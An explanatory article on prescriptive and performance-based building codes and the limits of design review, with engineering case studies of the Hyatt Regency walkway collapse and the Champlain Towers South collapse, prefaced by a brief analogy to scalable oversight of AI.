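# Prescriptive building codes and performance-based design review

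## How building codes and design review work

A building code is a set of legal requirements that buildings must meet, chiefly for the safety of the people in and around them. Anyone who wants to build applies for a permit to the building official, the public authority that checks the design against the code and grants or refuses the permit. This is routine for an ordinary house or office block, because the code's writers had such buildings in mind. It is harder when engineers propose a structure that the writers did not foresee, and the official must work out how to approve it. People who supervise AI systems face a similar problem, because those systems increasingly produce work that experts cannot reliably judge unaided. The search for ways to supervise such work is called scalable oversight. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) weigh specific rules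 against broad principles for the most capable AI systems. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close outside supervision, and adding rules over time.

### Prescriptive and performance-based codes

A prescriptive code fixes dimensions, materials, details or calculation methods in advance, while a performance-based code states what a building must achieve and leaves the method open. For the escape route from an office floor, a prescriptive rule might set a minimum stair width of 1.1 metres, while a performance rule might require that everyone can get out before smoke, heat or carbon monoxide overcomes them. New Zealand's fire clauses are performance-based. According to *Have your say on fire safety* (2024), a consultation notice from the country's building ministry, MBIE, they set conditions for evacuation time in terms of carbon monoxide, heat and smoke, and these conditions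 apply even if a fire safety system fails.

An inspector can check a prescriptive rule about a stair's dimensions with a tape measure. Checking a performance-based evacuation rule means estimating how long the route stays usable once a fire starts and how long the occupants need to leave, and showing that the first time is comfortably longer. Both estimates usually come from computer models, and somebody has to decide what temperature counts as too hot and what to assume about how people behave when they hear an alarm. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), which summarises a Harvard workshop of academic researchers and officials from a dozen US government agencies, gives both decisions as examples of the judgments that go into such a prediction.

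Most codes fall between purely prescriptive and purely performance-based. Performance rules also vary in how much judgment they require. For example, a rule might require that plants beside a railway track not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", or that they stay three feet away. Both rules let the railway choose whether to mow or spray, but an inspector has to use judgment to apply the first and can check the second by measuring the distance.

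### Acceptable and alternative solutions

Performance-based codes usually include a prescriptive option. Builders can follow a published method, called an acceptable solution, that automatically counts as meeting a performance requirement. Some countries use the term "deemed to satisfy". New Zealand, whose performance-based code came into force in 1993, publishes many acceptable solutions. MBIE's *How to support your building consent application* gives the example of a step-by-step method for insulating the wall of a house. The ministry also publishes calculation methods with the same status, such as those for structural strength. Builders don't have to use any of these methods, but councils must accept designs that follow them.

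An alternative solution is a design that falls outside the published methods but that the authority approves on evidence that it performs at least as well. MBIE's *Alternative solutions for compliance with the Building Code* lists the forms this evidence can take: calculations, test results and simulations, comparison with a published method, and comparison with something an authority has already accepted on a similar building.

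Prescriptive codes allow nearly the same flexibility as performance-based codes through a clause that permits alternatives. San Francisco's section 104A.2.8 is an example, and the San Francisco Department of Building Inspection's *Requirements and Guidelines for the Seismic Design of New Tall Buildings* (2008) reproduces it in full. The clause lets a builder use a material, design or method that the code does not prescribe if the building official approves it. The official must first find that the proposal is, for its purpose, "at least the equivalent" of what the code prescribes in strength, durability, fire resistance, safety and several other respects. The official must also require sufficient proof of the applicant's claims and record the decision. Engineers use this clause to design towers in the city that are taller than the standard earthquake rules allow.

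That clause measures a new design against the prescriptive code itself. An official therefore has to judge how well both the new design and a conventional one would perform, and the code gives no figure for the conventional one. Three practising structural engineers, Searer, Paret and Freeman, point out in *In Name Only* (2008) that complying with the earthquake rules does not assure any specific level of performance. Equivalence in strength can at least be calculated, but equivalence in "effectiveness" is largely a matter of opinion.

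The International Building Code, the model for most American codes, spells out more of the procedure. According to Shums Coda Associates' *2024 IBC Update*, written for trainees, the 2024 edition requires tests to be of a scale sufficient to predict how the finished construction will perform. Officials who refuse an alternative must give their reasons in writing, and they may demand a report from outside reviewers. The edition also adds an exception for alternatives that comply with a separate performance code, but it does not cover structural designs, so officials must still judge case by case whether an unusual structure is equivalent to what the code prescribes.

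Requesting approval usually involves a form, a fee and a meeting. Under the San Francisco Department of Building Inspection's *Procedures for Approval of Local Equivalencies* (2002), staff can approve a request, approve it with conditions, refuse it, refer it to another body, or put it on hold until the applicant sends more information. An applicant who is turned down can appeal to the department's director and then to a commission.

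### Demand, capacity and margin

Much of the evidence in structural cases compares demand, the force a part must carry, with capacity, the force at which it fails. The margin is the amount by which capacity exceeds expected demand.

Suppose the outer edge of a long balcony hangs from a row of steel hangers. Each hanger carries 15 kilonewtons of the balcony's own weight and, when the balcony is crowded, 25 kilonewtons of people, for a total demand of 40 kilonewtons. (A kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms.) In laboratory tests, sample hangers break at 100 kilonewtons, their ultimate strength, so the margin is 60 kilonewtons.

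No code lets the engineer use all of that 100. In the allowable-load method the code sets a safety factor, here 2, and the engineer divides the ultimate strength by it:

allowable load = ultimate strength ÷ safety factor = 100 ÷ 2 = 50 kilonewtons

The demand of 40 is below 50, so the hanger passes. Many newer codes split the safety factor into several factors. With values typical of American practice, the engineer multiplies the balcony's own weight by 1.2 and the weight of the crowd, which is harder to predict, by 1.6, and reduces the hanger's capacity to 75 percent. The demand becomes 58 and the capacity 75, so the hanger passes again.

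If the owner then tiles the balcony, demand on each hanger rises by 15 kilonewtons, from 40 to 55. This breaks the allowable-load rule, but the balcony stays up because the hangers fail only at 100. Some years later, rust has reduced their capacity to 60. The balcony still stands, but the margin has shrunk from 60 kilonewtons to 5, and a visitor leaning on the railing has no way of knowing. Officials cannot wait and see whether a design performs, because a standing building shows only that demand has so far stayed below capacity.

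Redundancy is the ability of a structure to keep standing after one part fails. If one of the original hangers snaps, its 40-kilonewton load shifts to the hangers on either side, which then carry 60 kilonewtons each and hold, provided the edge of the balcony is stiff enough to bridge the gap. A balcony that depends on a single hanger has no redundancy, even if that hanger can carry more than its expected load.

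### Who checks what

The engineer of record is the licensed engineer who seals the design and is legally responsible for it. Before issuing a permit, the building official's staff examine the drawings and calculations in a plan check. During construction, inspectors compare the work on site with the approved drawings and the code. They can find a missing bolt, but they seldom have reason or time to check whether the drawings specified enough bolts.

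Peer review is the examination of a design by outside engineers. The International Code Council's *BCAC PC Report* (2022), which contains a proposal for the model code's rules on alternatives, defines it as "an independent and objective technical review conducted by an approved third party". Searer and colleagues distinguish it from plan check, which they describe as a cursory review of mainly whether the engineer calculated the forces correctly and whether the details generally follow the prescriptive rules. Peer reviewers, they say, are supposed to study whether the design as a whole is appropriate.

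Design reviewers often cannot catch errors in a design. Searer and colleagues complain that reviewers work to tight budgets, rarely take responsibility for the design, and often see only the engineer's summaries of an analysis and work for the same client as the engineer. In one project, which added four storeys on top of an eight-storey concrete building, the engineer of record left thick reinforced half-height walls out of the computer model because they were considered architectural. Walls like these stop the lower part of a column from bending and concentrate damage in the short length above, a well-known cause of collapse. The reviewers approved the project after seeing summaries but no model. An outside party who paid for a separate study caught the error.

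### Why some rules are easy to verify

Steel hoops, or ties, run around the vertical bars in a concrete column and hold it together when an earthquake cracks it. A prescriptive rule can limit the spacing of the ties to, say, half the depth of the column. A plan checker can read the spacing off the drawing and compare it with the limit in a minute. The checker does not need to know why the limit is one half, and two checkers will reach the same answer.

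Ordinary structural calculations are nearly as easy to check when they are linear, meaning that twice the force produces twice the movement. A competent engineer can reproduce the main results by hand. But concrete does not behave linearly in a severe earthquake. It cracks, the steel inside it stretches, and the weakened part passes load to the parts around it, so the building's properties have changed slightly by the time each new jolt arrives. A nonlinear analysis program models this process by applying a ground motion in tiny time steps. At each step, it works out which parts have cracked or yielded and changes their stiffness before continuing.

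The result of the analysis depends heavily on the engineer's inputs, including how each part weakens, which ground motions to run, and which walls to include. The output is enormous, and Searer and colleagues call it difficult or impossible to check by hand. To verify it, a plan checker would need the model, the software, experience with both, and probably weeks. In an afternoon, the checker can only confirm that the engineer ran an analysis and that its summary reports acceptable results.

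This gap lets an engineer mislead reviewers, even unintentionally. Searer and colleagues helped review two new five-storey concrete buildings in the most severe American earthquake zone. The engineer had copied the computer's suggested reinforcement onto the drawings without checking it against the prescriptive rules, and much of the structure lacked required steel, including column ties. When the building official asked about such details, the engineer took a laptop to the department, showed how the model worked and described the design as performance-based. The official issued the permit. About a third of the way through construction, after the contractor and other engineers had raised doubts, the owner brought in three outside engineers. The engineer of record refused to give them the model and told them the analysis was too sophisticated to check by hand. They added up the building's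 weight, calculated the earthquake forces that the code prescribes, divided them among the walls with a spreadsheet and found the design badly deficient.

The analysis turned out to be an ordinary linear one, and the official didn't need to understand it to see from the drawings that the steel was missing. Searer and colleagues review designs professionally and chose their cases to make a point, so the paper can't be used to estimate how often this happens. It does show that an official can lose a sound prescriptive check by accepting that it no longer applies to a design.

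### The case for each approach

Fixed rules are easy to check, and they let engineers benefit from the lessons of past collapses. Searer and colleagues note that many earthquake provisions came from watching how real structures behaved in earthquakes, and others extend the results of laboratory tests. Fixed rules also suit small firms, which may prefer to be told what to do rather than pay to work it out. Coglianese and colleagues report the suggestion that such rules might be the better choice where the risk is high and existing technology works well.

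Because prescriptive rules grew out of past failures, they offer little guidance on kinds of structure that have not yet had the chance to fail. Revision is slow, with California adopting a new edition of its building standards every three years, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 231-25* (2025). Standard methods also fit unusual buildings badly, and MBIE acknowledges in *Alternative solutions for fire safety design* that its own generic requirements often do not suit complex projects. Several participants in the Harvard workshop objected that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf" over uncertainty, since the level of safety it provides may be unknown and nobody may have checked.

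Performance rules allow new designs, let firms find the cheapest way to a given result, and can cover hazards that emerge after the rules are written. They work only as well as someone can measure or predict performance. A regulator can monitor a smokestack's emissions continuously, but has to rely on a prediction of how a tower will behave in an earthquake that may not come for centuries. San Francisco's building department warns in its instructions for tall buildings that engineers' "ability to accurately predict the earthquake performance of a specific building is limited".

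Coglianese and colleagues describe how predictions of a building's performance can go wrong. No model covers every scenario, and researchers may not know what theirs leaves out. A building may change use or deteriorate after the prediction is made. Firms may interpret their own models generously, which one participant called "legitimate self-delusion". As the analysis grows more complex, fewer people can question it, and the government either relies on outside experts or accepts the applicant's work too readily.

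Coglianese (2017) argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance rules can work badly and even create new problems, especially where regulators cannot properly define, measure or monitor performance. The Regulatory Review's summary of the article, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, gives examples. Volkswagen evaded American emissions limits for seven years, though emissions are among the easiest kinds of performance to measure. Another example shows how designers may sacrifice goals that a rule leaves out. When US regulators required medicine containers that children could not open, manufacturers complied with containers that adults also struggled to open, so adults left them open and the risk of poisoning rose.

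It is still unclear which approach is safer overall. Several people at the Harvard workshop thought performance standards were preferable in the vast majority of situations. Coglianese and colleagues then searched the academic literature, asked around and posted the question to an international mailing list, but found no systematic study comparing performance standards with the alternatives. In 2017 Coglianese still described the case for performance standards as largely theoretical. For buildings, much of the useful evidence comes from investigators who traced particular failures back to the drawings, the calculations and the people who approved them.

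## The Hyatt Regency walkways, Kansas City, 1981

The Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, opened in July 1980. An atrium about 50 feet high joined its 40-storey tower to a lower block of ballrooms and restaurants. Three walkways crossed the atrium, at the second, third and fourth floors. The fourth-floor walkway ran directly above the second-floor one, while the third-floor walkway hung separately to the east. On 17 July 1981, between 1,500 and 2,000 people came to a dance in the atrium. At about 7:05 p.m., the fourth-floor walkway fell onto the second-floor one, and both landed on the crowd.

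Judge Smith put the number of dead at 114 in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the appeal ruling on the engineers' licences. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) gives the federal count of 113 dead and 186 injured. NIST, the same agency under its present name, repeats those figures in its summary, *Walkway Collapse Kansas City Missouri 1981* (2011).

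The walkways were subject to a prescriptive code. Kansas City had adopted the model 1976 Uniform Building Code almost unchanged, and the code's rules for steel came from the American Institute of Steel Construction, the industry's standards body. The rules set the weight of people a walkway had to carry, the method for the steel calculations, and the safety factor.

### One rod or two

Each walkway was about 120 feet long and had four spans. Its ends rested on the buildings. At each of the three joints between spans, it sat on a steel crossbeam held up by a vertical rod at each end, so each walkway hung from six connections between a beam and a rod. Each beam was a hollow box made of two C-shaped steel channels welded together along their open edges. The rods passed through holes in the welded seams, and the beam rested on a nut and washer on each rod.

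The force on one of these connections takes a few lines to work out. A 30-foot span of the fourth-floor walkway weighed 16,500 pounds, going by the drawings. At the required 100 pounds per square foot, a full crowd added 24,100 pounds, for a total of 40,600. Each beam carried half of the span on either side, which comes to one whole span, and its two connections shared that load equally. Each connection therefore had to carry about 20,300 pounds, or 20.3 kips. (A kip is 1,000 pounds of force, about 4.4 kilonewtons.)

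In the original drawings, each rod ran in one piece from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. A nut under the fourth-floor beam held up the fourth-floor walkway, and a nut lower on the same rod held up the second-floor walkway. Each nut carried 20.3 kips, and only the rod above the fourth floor carried both walkways.

The builders used two rods instead. One ran from the roof and stopped just under the fourth-floor beam. The other started at the fourth-floor beam, four inches further in, and ran down to the second floor. The second-floor walkway now hung from the fourth-floor beam, so the nut under that beam had to hold up both:

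one continuous rod: force on the fourth-floor connection = one walkway = 20.3 kips

two rods: force on the fourth-floor connection = two walkways = 40.7 kips (the sum before rounding)

The rods carried the same forces as in the original design. The change was like two people hanging from one rope when the lower one lets go and grabs the upper one's ankles. The load on the rope stays the same, but the upper person's hands now hold twice the weight.

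### The federal investigation

Kansas City's mayor asked the National Bureau of Standards on 22 July to find the most probable cause of the collapse. A court order at first limited its engineers to looking, measuring and photographing. Later orders let them weigh sections of the fallen walkways and cut out pieces for testing. The engineers also requested the original structural calculations through the mayor's office but never obtained them.

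To estimate the load, the investigators needed to know how many people had been on the walkways. Witnesses disagreed, some putting 40 or 50 people on the fourth-floor walkway alone. A television crew had filmed parts of the walkways a few minutes earlier but was changing batteries when the walkways fell. From the tape, the investigators estimated that about 40 people were on the second-floor walkway and took 63 as an upper limit for the two together. They allowed 159 pounds per person. When weighed, the walkways themselves were about 8 percent heavier than the drawings implied.

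On these figures the most heavily loaded connection carried 21.4 kips, of which 18.9 was the walkways' own weight and only 2.5 was people. The investigators also checked whether the dancing mattered. They took the tempo from a recording of the music, worked out how the walkways would have vibrated, and estimated that each dancing couple added about 95 pounds of force to a rod, which is too little to explain the collapse.

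To measure the connections' capacity, the investigators built copies of the box beams in the laboratory and pulled on the rods until the connections failed. They then tested a beam from the wreckage, which gave similar results. Capacity rose in proportion to the area of the weld and averaged 18.6 kips for the six fourth-floor connections. Bernhardt (2016), in the *Structural Failures* column of the engineers' magazine STRUCTURE, writes that in such a connection the force of the nut split the weld along the bottom of the box, the two halves bent upward, and the nut and washer pulled through the beam.

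On these estimates, all six connections were overloaded, and at two of them the walkways' weight alone exceeded the average capacity. The walkways may have stood for a year because the connections were stronger than average. Tests put the capacity of the most heavily loaded connection between 16.3 and 20.2 kips, and the beam from the wreckage tested towards the stronger end. The load at the collapse may also have been lower than estimated, since there may have been fewer than 63 people on the walkways. The bent rods and beams suggest that the failure began at the east end of the middle fourth-floor beam. The other connections had no spare capacity to take up its load, so both walkways fell.

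The investigators checked for faulty steel and careless welding, either of which could have produced the same wreckage. The steel met its specification. The long welds were shallower than the welding code required, but extra tack welds inside the beams more than made up the difference. The investigators did not find that small cracks already in the welds had started the failure.

### What the percentages measure

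According to Bernhardt, the code required the fourth-floor connection to support 40.7 kips, but its capacity in tests was only 18.6 kips. The load on it at the collapse was 21.3 kips. The federal report gives that load as 21.4 kips, but the difference does not affect the discussion below.

The 40.7 kips is a working load, the most the connection should have had to carry in use. The code also required a safety factor of at least 1.67, so a connection that met the code should have held at least 68 kips (1.67 × 40.7) before failing. The original one-rod connection would have needed to hold at least 33.9 kips (1.67 × 20.3), but the National Bureau of Standards estimated from its tests that it would have failed at about 20.5 kips.

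| Forces in kips | Two rods, as built | One rod, as first drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Working load under the code | 40.7 | 20.3 |
| Expected capacity (× 1.67) | 68 | 33.9 |
| Capacity from tests | 18.6 | 20.5 |
| Tested capacity ÷ expected capacity | 27% | 60% |
| Highest load on the evening of the collapse | 21.4 | 11.5 |
| Load that evening ÷ expected capacity | 31% | 34% |

The federal abstract gives two percentages, 31 and 60, that measure different things. The worst connection failed under 31 percent of the load that a code-compliant one could have carried. The connection as originally designed would have had 60 percent of the strength it needed. The comparable figure for the connection as built is 27 percent (18.6 ÷ 68). Smith confuses the two measures in a footnote that gives 31 percent as the capacity of the connection as built.

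The one-rod connection would have survived that evening, when it would have carried 11.5 kips against a capacity of 20.5 kips. It would still have been a bad connection, because the code's full load of 20.3 kips would have left it almost no safety margin. The wider third-floor walkway, which was built with one-rod connections, did not fall, but its connections would probably have failed before reaching the 23.1 kips they needed to carry.

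### Why nobody calculated the connection

Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm G.C.E., was the engineer of record, and Daniel Duncan ran the project under him. Neither they nor the steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, designed the connection.

Structural engineers often leave the design of connections to the fabricator. Smith explains that this works for ordinary connections, because staff without engineering training can look them up in the steel institute's manual. The beam-and-rod connection was not in the manual, so somebody had to calculate it, and Duncan testified that he expected Havens to do so. But G.C.E.'s drawings showed what looked like a finished connection and left out the loads that Duncan had noted on his preliminary sketches, so Havens reasonably assumed the design was complete. In *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, a lawyer and engineer's reading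 of the ruling, Rechtien (2014) concludes that either firm could have designed the connection, but neither did because the drawings were unclear.

Staff changes made this worse. According to the chronology Bernhardt follows, the project engineer and senior designer who knew the background of the design left the engineering firm early. Havens passed its half-finished drawings to an outside drafting firm, which also assumed that the connection had been designed.

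Those were the shop drawings, the detailed drawings from which a fabricator cuts, drills and welds each piece. The engineer reviews them before work starts. In early 1979 Havens asked to replace the continuous rod with two shorter ones, so that it would not have to thread the rod along its whole length to get a nut up to the fourth floor. How the engineers agreed is disputed. *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* (The Engineer, 2006), a case study adapted from Texas A&M University teaching material, reports that Havens swore it had telephoned G.C.E. for approval and that G.C.E. denied receiving the call. In Bernhardt's account, the project manager approved the change on condition that Havens submit a formal request, which Havens never did. The licensing hearing found that Duncan approved the change and assured one of the architects it was structurally sound without having made the necessary calculations.

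G.C.E. received 42 shop drawings on 16 February 1979, including the new connection, and returned them ten days later with its review stamp. The contractor and the architect also stamped them. A technician at G.C.E. had compared the sizes and materials with the design drawings and had asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan answered that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". That was true of the forces in the rods but not of the force on the fourth-floor connection. The firm's own procedures called for a detailed check of any connection outside the manual, but Duncan didn't make one. The shop drawings didn't show the parts assembled, and he didn't sketch how they fitted together, though doing so was standard practice.

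In March 1978, during plan check, the city's building officials wrote six pages of notes on how long the walkway steel would withstand a fire, and the architects agreed to enclose it in gypsum board. The board made up about 13 percent of the walkways' finished weight, most of which hung from the undersized connections. The National Bureau of Standards could not tell whether the structural engineers ever allowed for the board's weight. Its report mentions no question from the officials about the strength of the connections, and they approved drawings on which the connections were too weak.

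Site inspection offered little protection because the builders had followed the shop drawings. An inspection firm reported in August 1979 that it could not reach the walkways to check their bolts.

The project team had one more chance to catch the problem with the walkways after part of the atrium roof fell on 14 October 1979, during construction, because of poor workmanship. The owner hired an outside engineering firm, Seiden-Page, to explain the roof collapse, and its contract did not require it to look further. The owner and architect also paid G.C.E. to recheck the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. G.C.E. then reported that it had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory, although it had checked only the roof steel. The architect's site log for 30 October records a report that workers were refusing to go on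 the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by the team inspecting the atrium's connections. The next entry on the walkways that federal investigators found, from December, is about a clash between pipes and the hangers for some granite.

SGH, an engineering firm hired by the construction manager's insurer, investigated separately. Its client had an interest in who was blamed, but SGH's *Hyatt Regency Hotel Walkway* describes the same two errors: a badly flawed connection and a change that doubled the load on it. SGH blames a widespread breakdown in communication and quality procedures.

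### The licences

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint against Gillum, Duncan and G.C.E. in 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found gross negligence, and the board revoked all three licences. The engineers appealed, arguing among other things that by custom they could rely on the fabricator to design connections. The appeal court rejected that argument in 1988, holding that under Missouri law an engineer who seals drawings is responsible for the whole structural design, whoever does the work, unless the engineer disclaims part of it in writing. The court struck out one finding against Gillum, over the false assurances about the atrium review, because the board had not included it in its complaint. A grand jury found no evidence of a crime.

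### A check that would have caught it

The code already required the connection to have more than three times the strength it had. To make the walkways safe, someone had to apply that rule to one detail, which took no new rule and no judgment about an unfamiliar kind of performance.

The National Bureau of Standards concluded, however, that without tests or a proven model, nobody could be reasonably certain how much load such a connection would carry. The code's standard formulas assume that a load presses directly on the upright sides of a beam, but here the nut pressed on the thin steel between them, so an engineer in 1979 could not have looked up the figure of 18.6 kips.

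A checker could have rejected the drawing without that figure. The weight of two walkways and their crowds adds up to 40.7 kips, about 18 tonnes, on a single nut and washer bearing on steel three-sixteenths of an inch thick at its edge. The steel institute's rules call for stiffeners or a bearing plate where a concentrated load would overstress the beam, and the drawing showed neither. Approximate hand methods could have taken the check further. *Hyatt-Regency Walkway Collapse*, a 1983 paper in the Journal of Structural Engineering, applied such methods to connections strengthened with a heavy washer plate or an end plate, tested replicas, and found generally good agreement with the federal conclusions.

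The rod was even easier to check. It was 1¼ inches thick, with a little under one square inch of effective steel after threading. The code allowed about 21.6 kips per square inch on the steel shown in the drawings, so the allowable load on the rod was roughly 21 kips. The rod needed to carry 40.7 kips under either arrangement. G.C.E. had meant to specify stronger steel, but by Bernhardt's figures even that would have allowed only 34.9 kips. The rods did not break, and fixing them alone would not have saved the walkways. But an engineer who had done this calculation when the technician asked about the rods would have found that they failed the check and had a reason to look at what they were holding up.

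It is less clear whether an outside reviewer would have done the calculation. No outside engineer had the job of checking the walkways, and the independent reviewers of a Miami footbridge that collapsed in 2018 had missed a weak connection in its design. Smith claims only that the faults in the original drawings might not have mattered if G.C.E. had reviewed the shop drawings properly.

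## Champlain Towers South, Surfside, 2021

Champlain Towers South was a block of 136 condominiums on the Atlantic shore in Surfside, a town in Miami-Dade County, Florida. It had 12 storeys and a penthouse, and its basement garage extended under a pool deck and some street-level parking. At about 1:22 a.m. on 24 June 2021, 40 years after construction ended, the middle and east parts of the tower collapsed, killing 98 people and leaving only the west part standing. There had been no storm, explosion or other obvious cause.

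Like the Hyatt, the building was designed under a prescriptive code. Its designers used the 1977 edition of ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's code for structural concrete, according to Foreman, Estrich and Lane (2026) in *Structural Building Codes and Standards Developers Respond to Champlain Towers South Collapse*. The code set formulas for the strength of slabs, columns and the joints between them, and specified many details of the reinforcing steel.

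NIST, which had investigated the Hyatt under its older name, had a first team on site within 48 hours. Judith Mitrani-Reiser and Glenn Bell led the investigation and presented its technical findings in a film on 22 June 2026. NIST's *Video Transcript* (2026) gives the full text. They say they are confident in the findings but may change details if new evidence appears. The final report and recommendations are still to come. NIST postponed the public draft from 2025 to 2026, and in mid-November 2026 the newest item on its web page *Building damage and repair* was a September notice about the agency's investigations.

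### Punching shear

Most of the pool deck was a flat plate, a concrete slab that sits directly on its columns. Such a slab sags between the columns and bends downward around each one, which stretches its top surface there. Steel bars near the top resist the stretching. Under enough load, diagonal cracks open from the edge of the column up through the slab. When a crack grows too wide for its rough faces to grip each other, the slab breaks loose around a cone of concrete left on top of the column. Engineers call this punching shear because the column appears to have punched through the slab.

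For an ordinary square column, the 1977 code gave the capacity of the connection as

capacity = 4 × √(concrete strength) × perimeter × depth

Depth is the distance from the underside of the slab to the top steel. The perimeter is measured along a square around the column, half the depth out from each face. Strength is in pounds per square inch and lengths are in inches.

A hypothetical connection has an 8-inch slab, a 12-inch column and concrete with a strength of 3,000 pounds per square inch. With the steel properly placed, the effective depth is 6.5 inches and the critical perimeter is 74 inches, giving a capacity of about 105 kips. The column supports 500 square feet of deck weighing 68 kips, and the code required the design to allow for a crowd weighing another 50 kips. The code multiplied the deck's weight by 1.4 and the crowd's by 1.7, for a total of 180 kips, and let the designer count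 only 85 percent of the capacity, or about 90 kips. The connection therefore has half the strength the code required, but it can still stand when the deck is empty because it carries only 68 kips.

### From early June to 24 June

The failure most likely began under the pool deck about three weeks before the tower fell. A witness found the gate between the deck and the street-level parking jammed because one side had dropped just under half an inch. A photograph from the same period shows a long horizontal crack in a nearby planter wall and severe damage at the corner where the wall met a planter box. A photograph taken 14 months earlier shows no damage there. NIST attributes these signs to a punching failure at a column near the gate and the planter.

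About a week before the collapse, the repaired gate jammed again, and this time the drop was about an inch. Long-standing leaks in the garage ceiling dried up, and water began to run down all four faces of the next column to the east, more of it each day. A witness noticed that the ceiling around that column had changed height. The investigators conclude that this slab-column connection had also failed in punching shear.

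Neither failure brought the slab down. It probably sank an inch or two at the two columns, while the surrounding deck held it up, partly by bending and partly by wedging it in place like a very shallow arch. The deck therefore had some redundancy, but the neighbouring columns now carried extra load through connections that were also weak.

On 23 June a resident saw a gap between the planter and the deck. Nine hours before the collapse, water was dripping from a crack in the garage ceiling, and the slab was lower on one side of the crack than the other. Six hours later the water was pouring as if from a tap.

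The last car drove into the garage at about 1:13 a.m., and no witness saw a fallen slab there. Around then, some people heard crackling that sounded like renovation work. A few minutes later, part of the parking deck had fallen into the garage. At 1:16, someone in the building called 911 and reported an earthquake. Witnesses saw the pool deck collapse bay by bay from south to north, until the collapse reached the base of the tower.

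Two beams tied the deck to columns at the tower's south face. As the deck fell, the beams tore away and pulled concrete out of the joints, each of which supported 13 storeys. The joints held for several minutes and then crushed. The columns above them dropped, and the slabs of the middle part failed in punching shear one after another, from south to north. The falling middle part set the east part swaying, and the columns near the ground there gave way when the 12th floor had moved about 21 inches to the west. The collapse stopped at the west part because a concrete wall held along some of the boundary and, elsewhere along it, the slabs tore before they could overload the next columns.

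### How NIST tested its explanation

The investigators examined about two dozen ways the collapse could have started. Ground settlement and pile failure seemed unlikely, because satellite data showed no settlement in the previous five years and the foundation piles were strong enough in both calculations and tests. Residents had blamed the construction of 87 Park, a neighbouring tower finished in 2019, where a contractor had driven steel sheets into the ground about nine feet from Champlain's basement wall. Vibration records and computer models indicated that the vibration was too weak to damage the critical connections by the time it reached them. The models also confirmed that residents would have felt it, since people notice vibrations far too small to harm even a fragile structure.

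Investigators took longer to discount a failure that began inside the tower. In June 2025, NIST (2025) still rated it fairly likely that a basement column had shortened or that a joint at the tower's edge had been crushed, either of which might have set off the failure of the weak deck. In September, Mitrani-Reiser and Bell (2025), in *Summary of the Champlain Towers South NCST Investigation Progress*, reported tests that counted against both possibilities. Some basement columns had short lap splices, where two bars overlap to pass force from one to the other. Replicas of those columns broke suddenly and explosively in the laboratory, whereas the real column would have had to shorten and still hold up the tower for several more minutes. Replicas of the edge joints, with the deck still attached, held more than the load estimated for the night of the collapse.

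Researchers at the University of Washington built eight full-scale replicas of the deck's slab-column connections. Each had a piece of slab 10 feet 6 inches square, made with stone from the quarry area thought to have supplied the original builders. The researchers loaded each slab with eight hydraulic jacks until it failed. They had first corroded the top steel in some replicas with salt water and an electric current, to measure how much strength corrosion removes.

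Engineers at the University of Minnesota built two full-scale copies of the joint between the deck and the tower. They loaded each column with 650,000 pounds, the load on the original column on the night of the collapse, and then broke the deck beam away. The joint lost strength, its steel bars buckled and the column began to drop. Two specimens are a small sample, but security footage supports the result. In the first frame of the tower's fall, the facade between two columns had already dropped about 100 inches without changing shape, so the columns must have failed low in the building.

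The team then compared demand with capacity in the deck as it stood in 2021. A computer model calculated the demand, which was the load on each connection and the amount the slab rotated near the column. For capacity, the team used critical shear crack theory, the basis of the European punching rules. In this theory, the diagonal crack widens as the slab rotates, which reduces the force it can carry. On a graph of load against rotation, demand therefore rises with rotation while capacity falls. The theory predicts failure if the two curves meet, allowing for uncertainty in both. The investigators adjusted the capacity curve to fit their eight tests and to account for corrosion in the steel.

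This analysis and the tests left six deck connections as candidates for the first failure. Photographs and witness accounts narrowed them to two. NIST accepts that the failure could have spread from there by slightly different routes, since several fit both the mechanics and the evidence.

### Where the margin went

NIST hired a design firm to check the original structural drawings against the codes of the time and current codes. The firm found too little strength in bending and at the columns throughout the pool deck and part of the parking slab. In some places the design provided less than half the strength that the codes of the time required.

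The builders then weakened the slab further. The drawings called for ¾ inch of concrete over the top steel, but the investigators generally measured about 2 inches, so the bars sat too low. Near the columns, the bars were 20 to 40 percent farther apart than on the drawings. At least a quarter of them were supposed to pass directly over the column. In one example that meant four bars in each direction, but only two did.

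In the invented connection, steel that sits 1¼ inches too low cuts the depth from 6.5 inches to 5.25 and the capacity from 105 kips to 79. A layer of sand and paving might add 7 kips to the everyday load. The margin shrinks as follows:

| Invented connection, in kips | Everyday load | Capacity | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the code required | 68 | 212 | 144 |
| As drawn | 68 | 105 | 37 |
| Steel too low | 68 | 79 | 11 |
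| Sand and paving added | 75 | 79 | 4 |

Champlain's deck carried extra weight from large planters that the drawings did not show, and the planters held palm trees until 2017. During repairs in 1996 and 1997, contractors removed most of the old tiles, laid a new waterproof membrane and added sand and pavers. But NIST attributes most of the lost safety margin to the building's original design and construction.

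The design alone does not explain why the deck failed in 2021. The investigators found no sudden event, and they name corrosion as the most likely final step toward failure. The repairs of the 1990s had not stopped the leaks, and in places the concrete held enough salt to keep the steel rusting. The evidence for corrosion's role is thinner than the evidence about the design, because the investigators recovered few bars from the most critical connections. They relied on corroded bars from nearby parts of the deck and on tests showing that moderate corrosion can significantly weaken a connection.

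### The limits of the 1977 code

Bell gives two main reasons for the low margins. The construction departed from the drawings, and the design departed severely from the codes of the day. Bell also cites "some limitations in those codes and standards". NIST has yet to spell out these limitations or say how much of the weakness they explain. Foreman and colleagues report that since 1977 the concrete code has changed its rules on punching shear and added requirements for structural integrity and many more provisions on exposure to salt.

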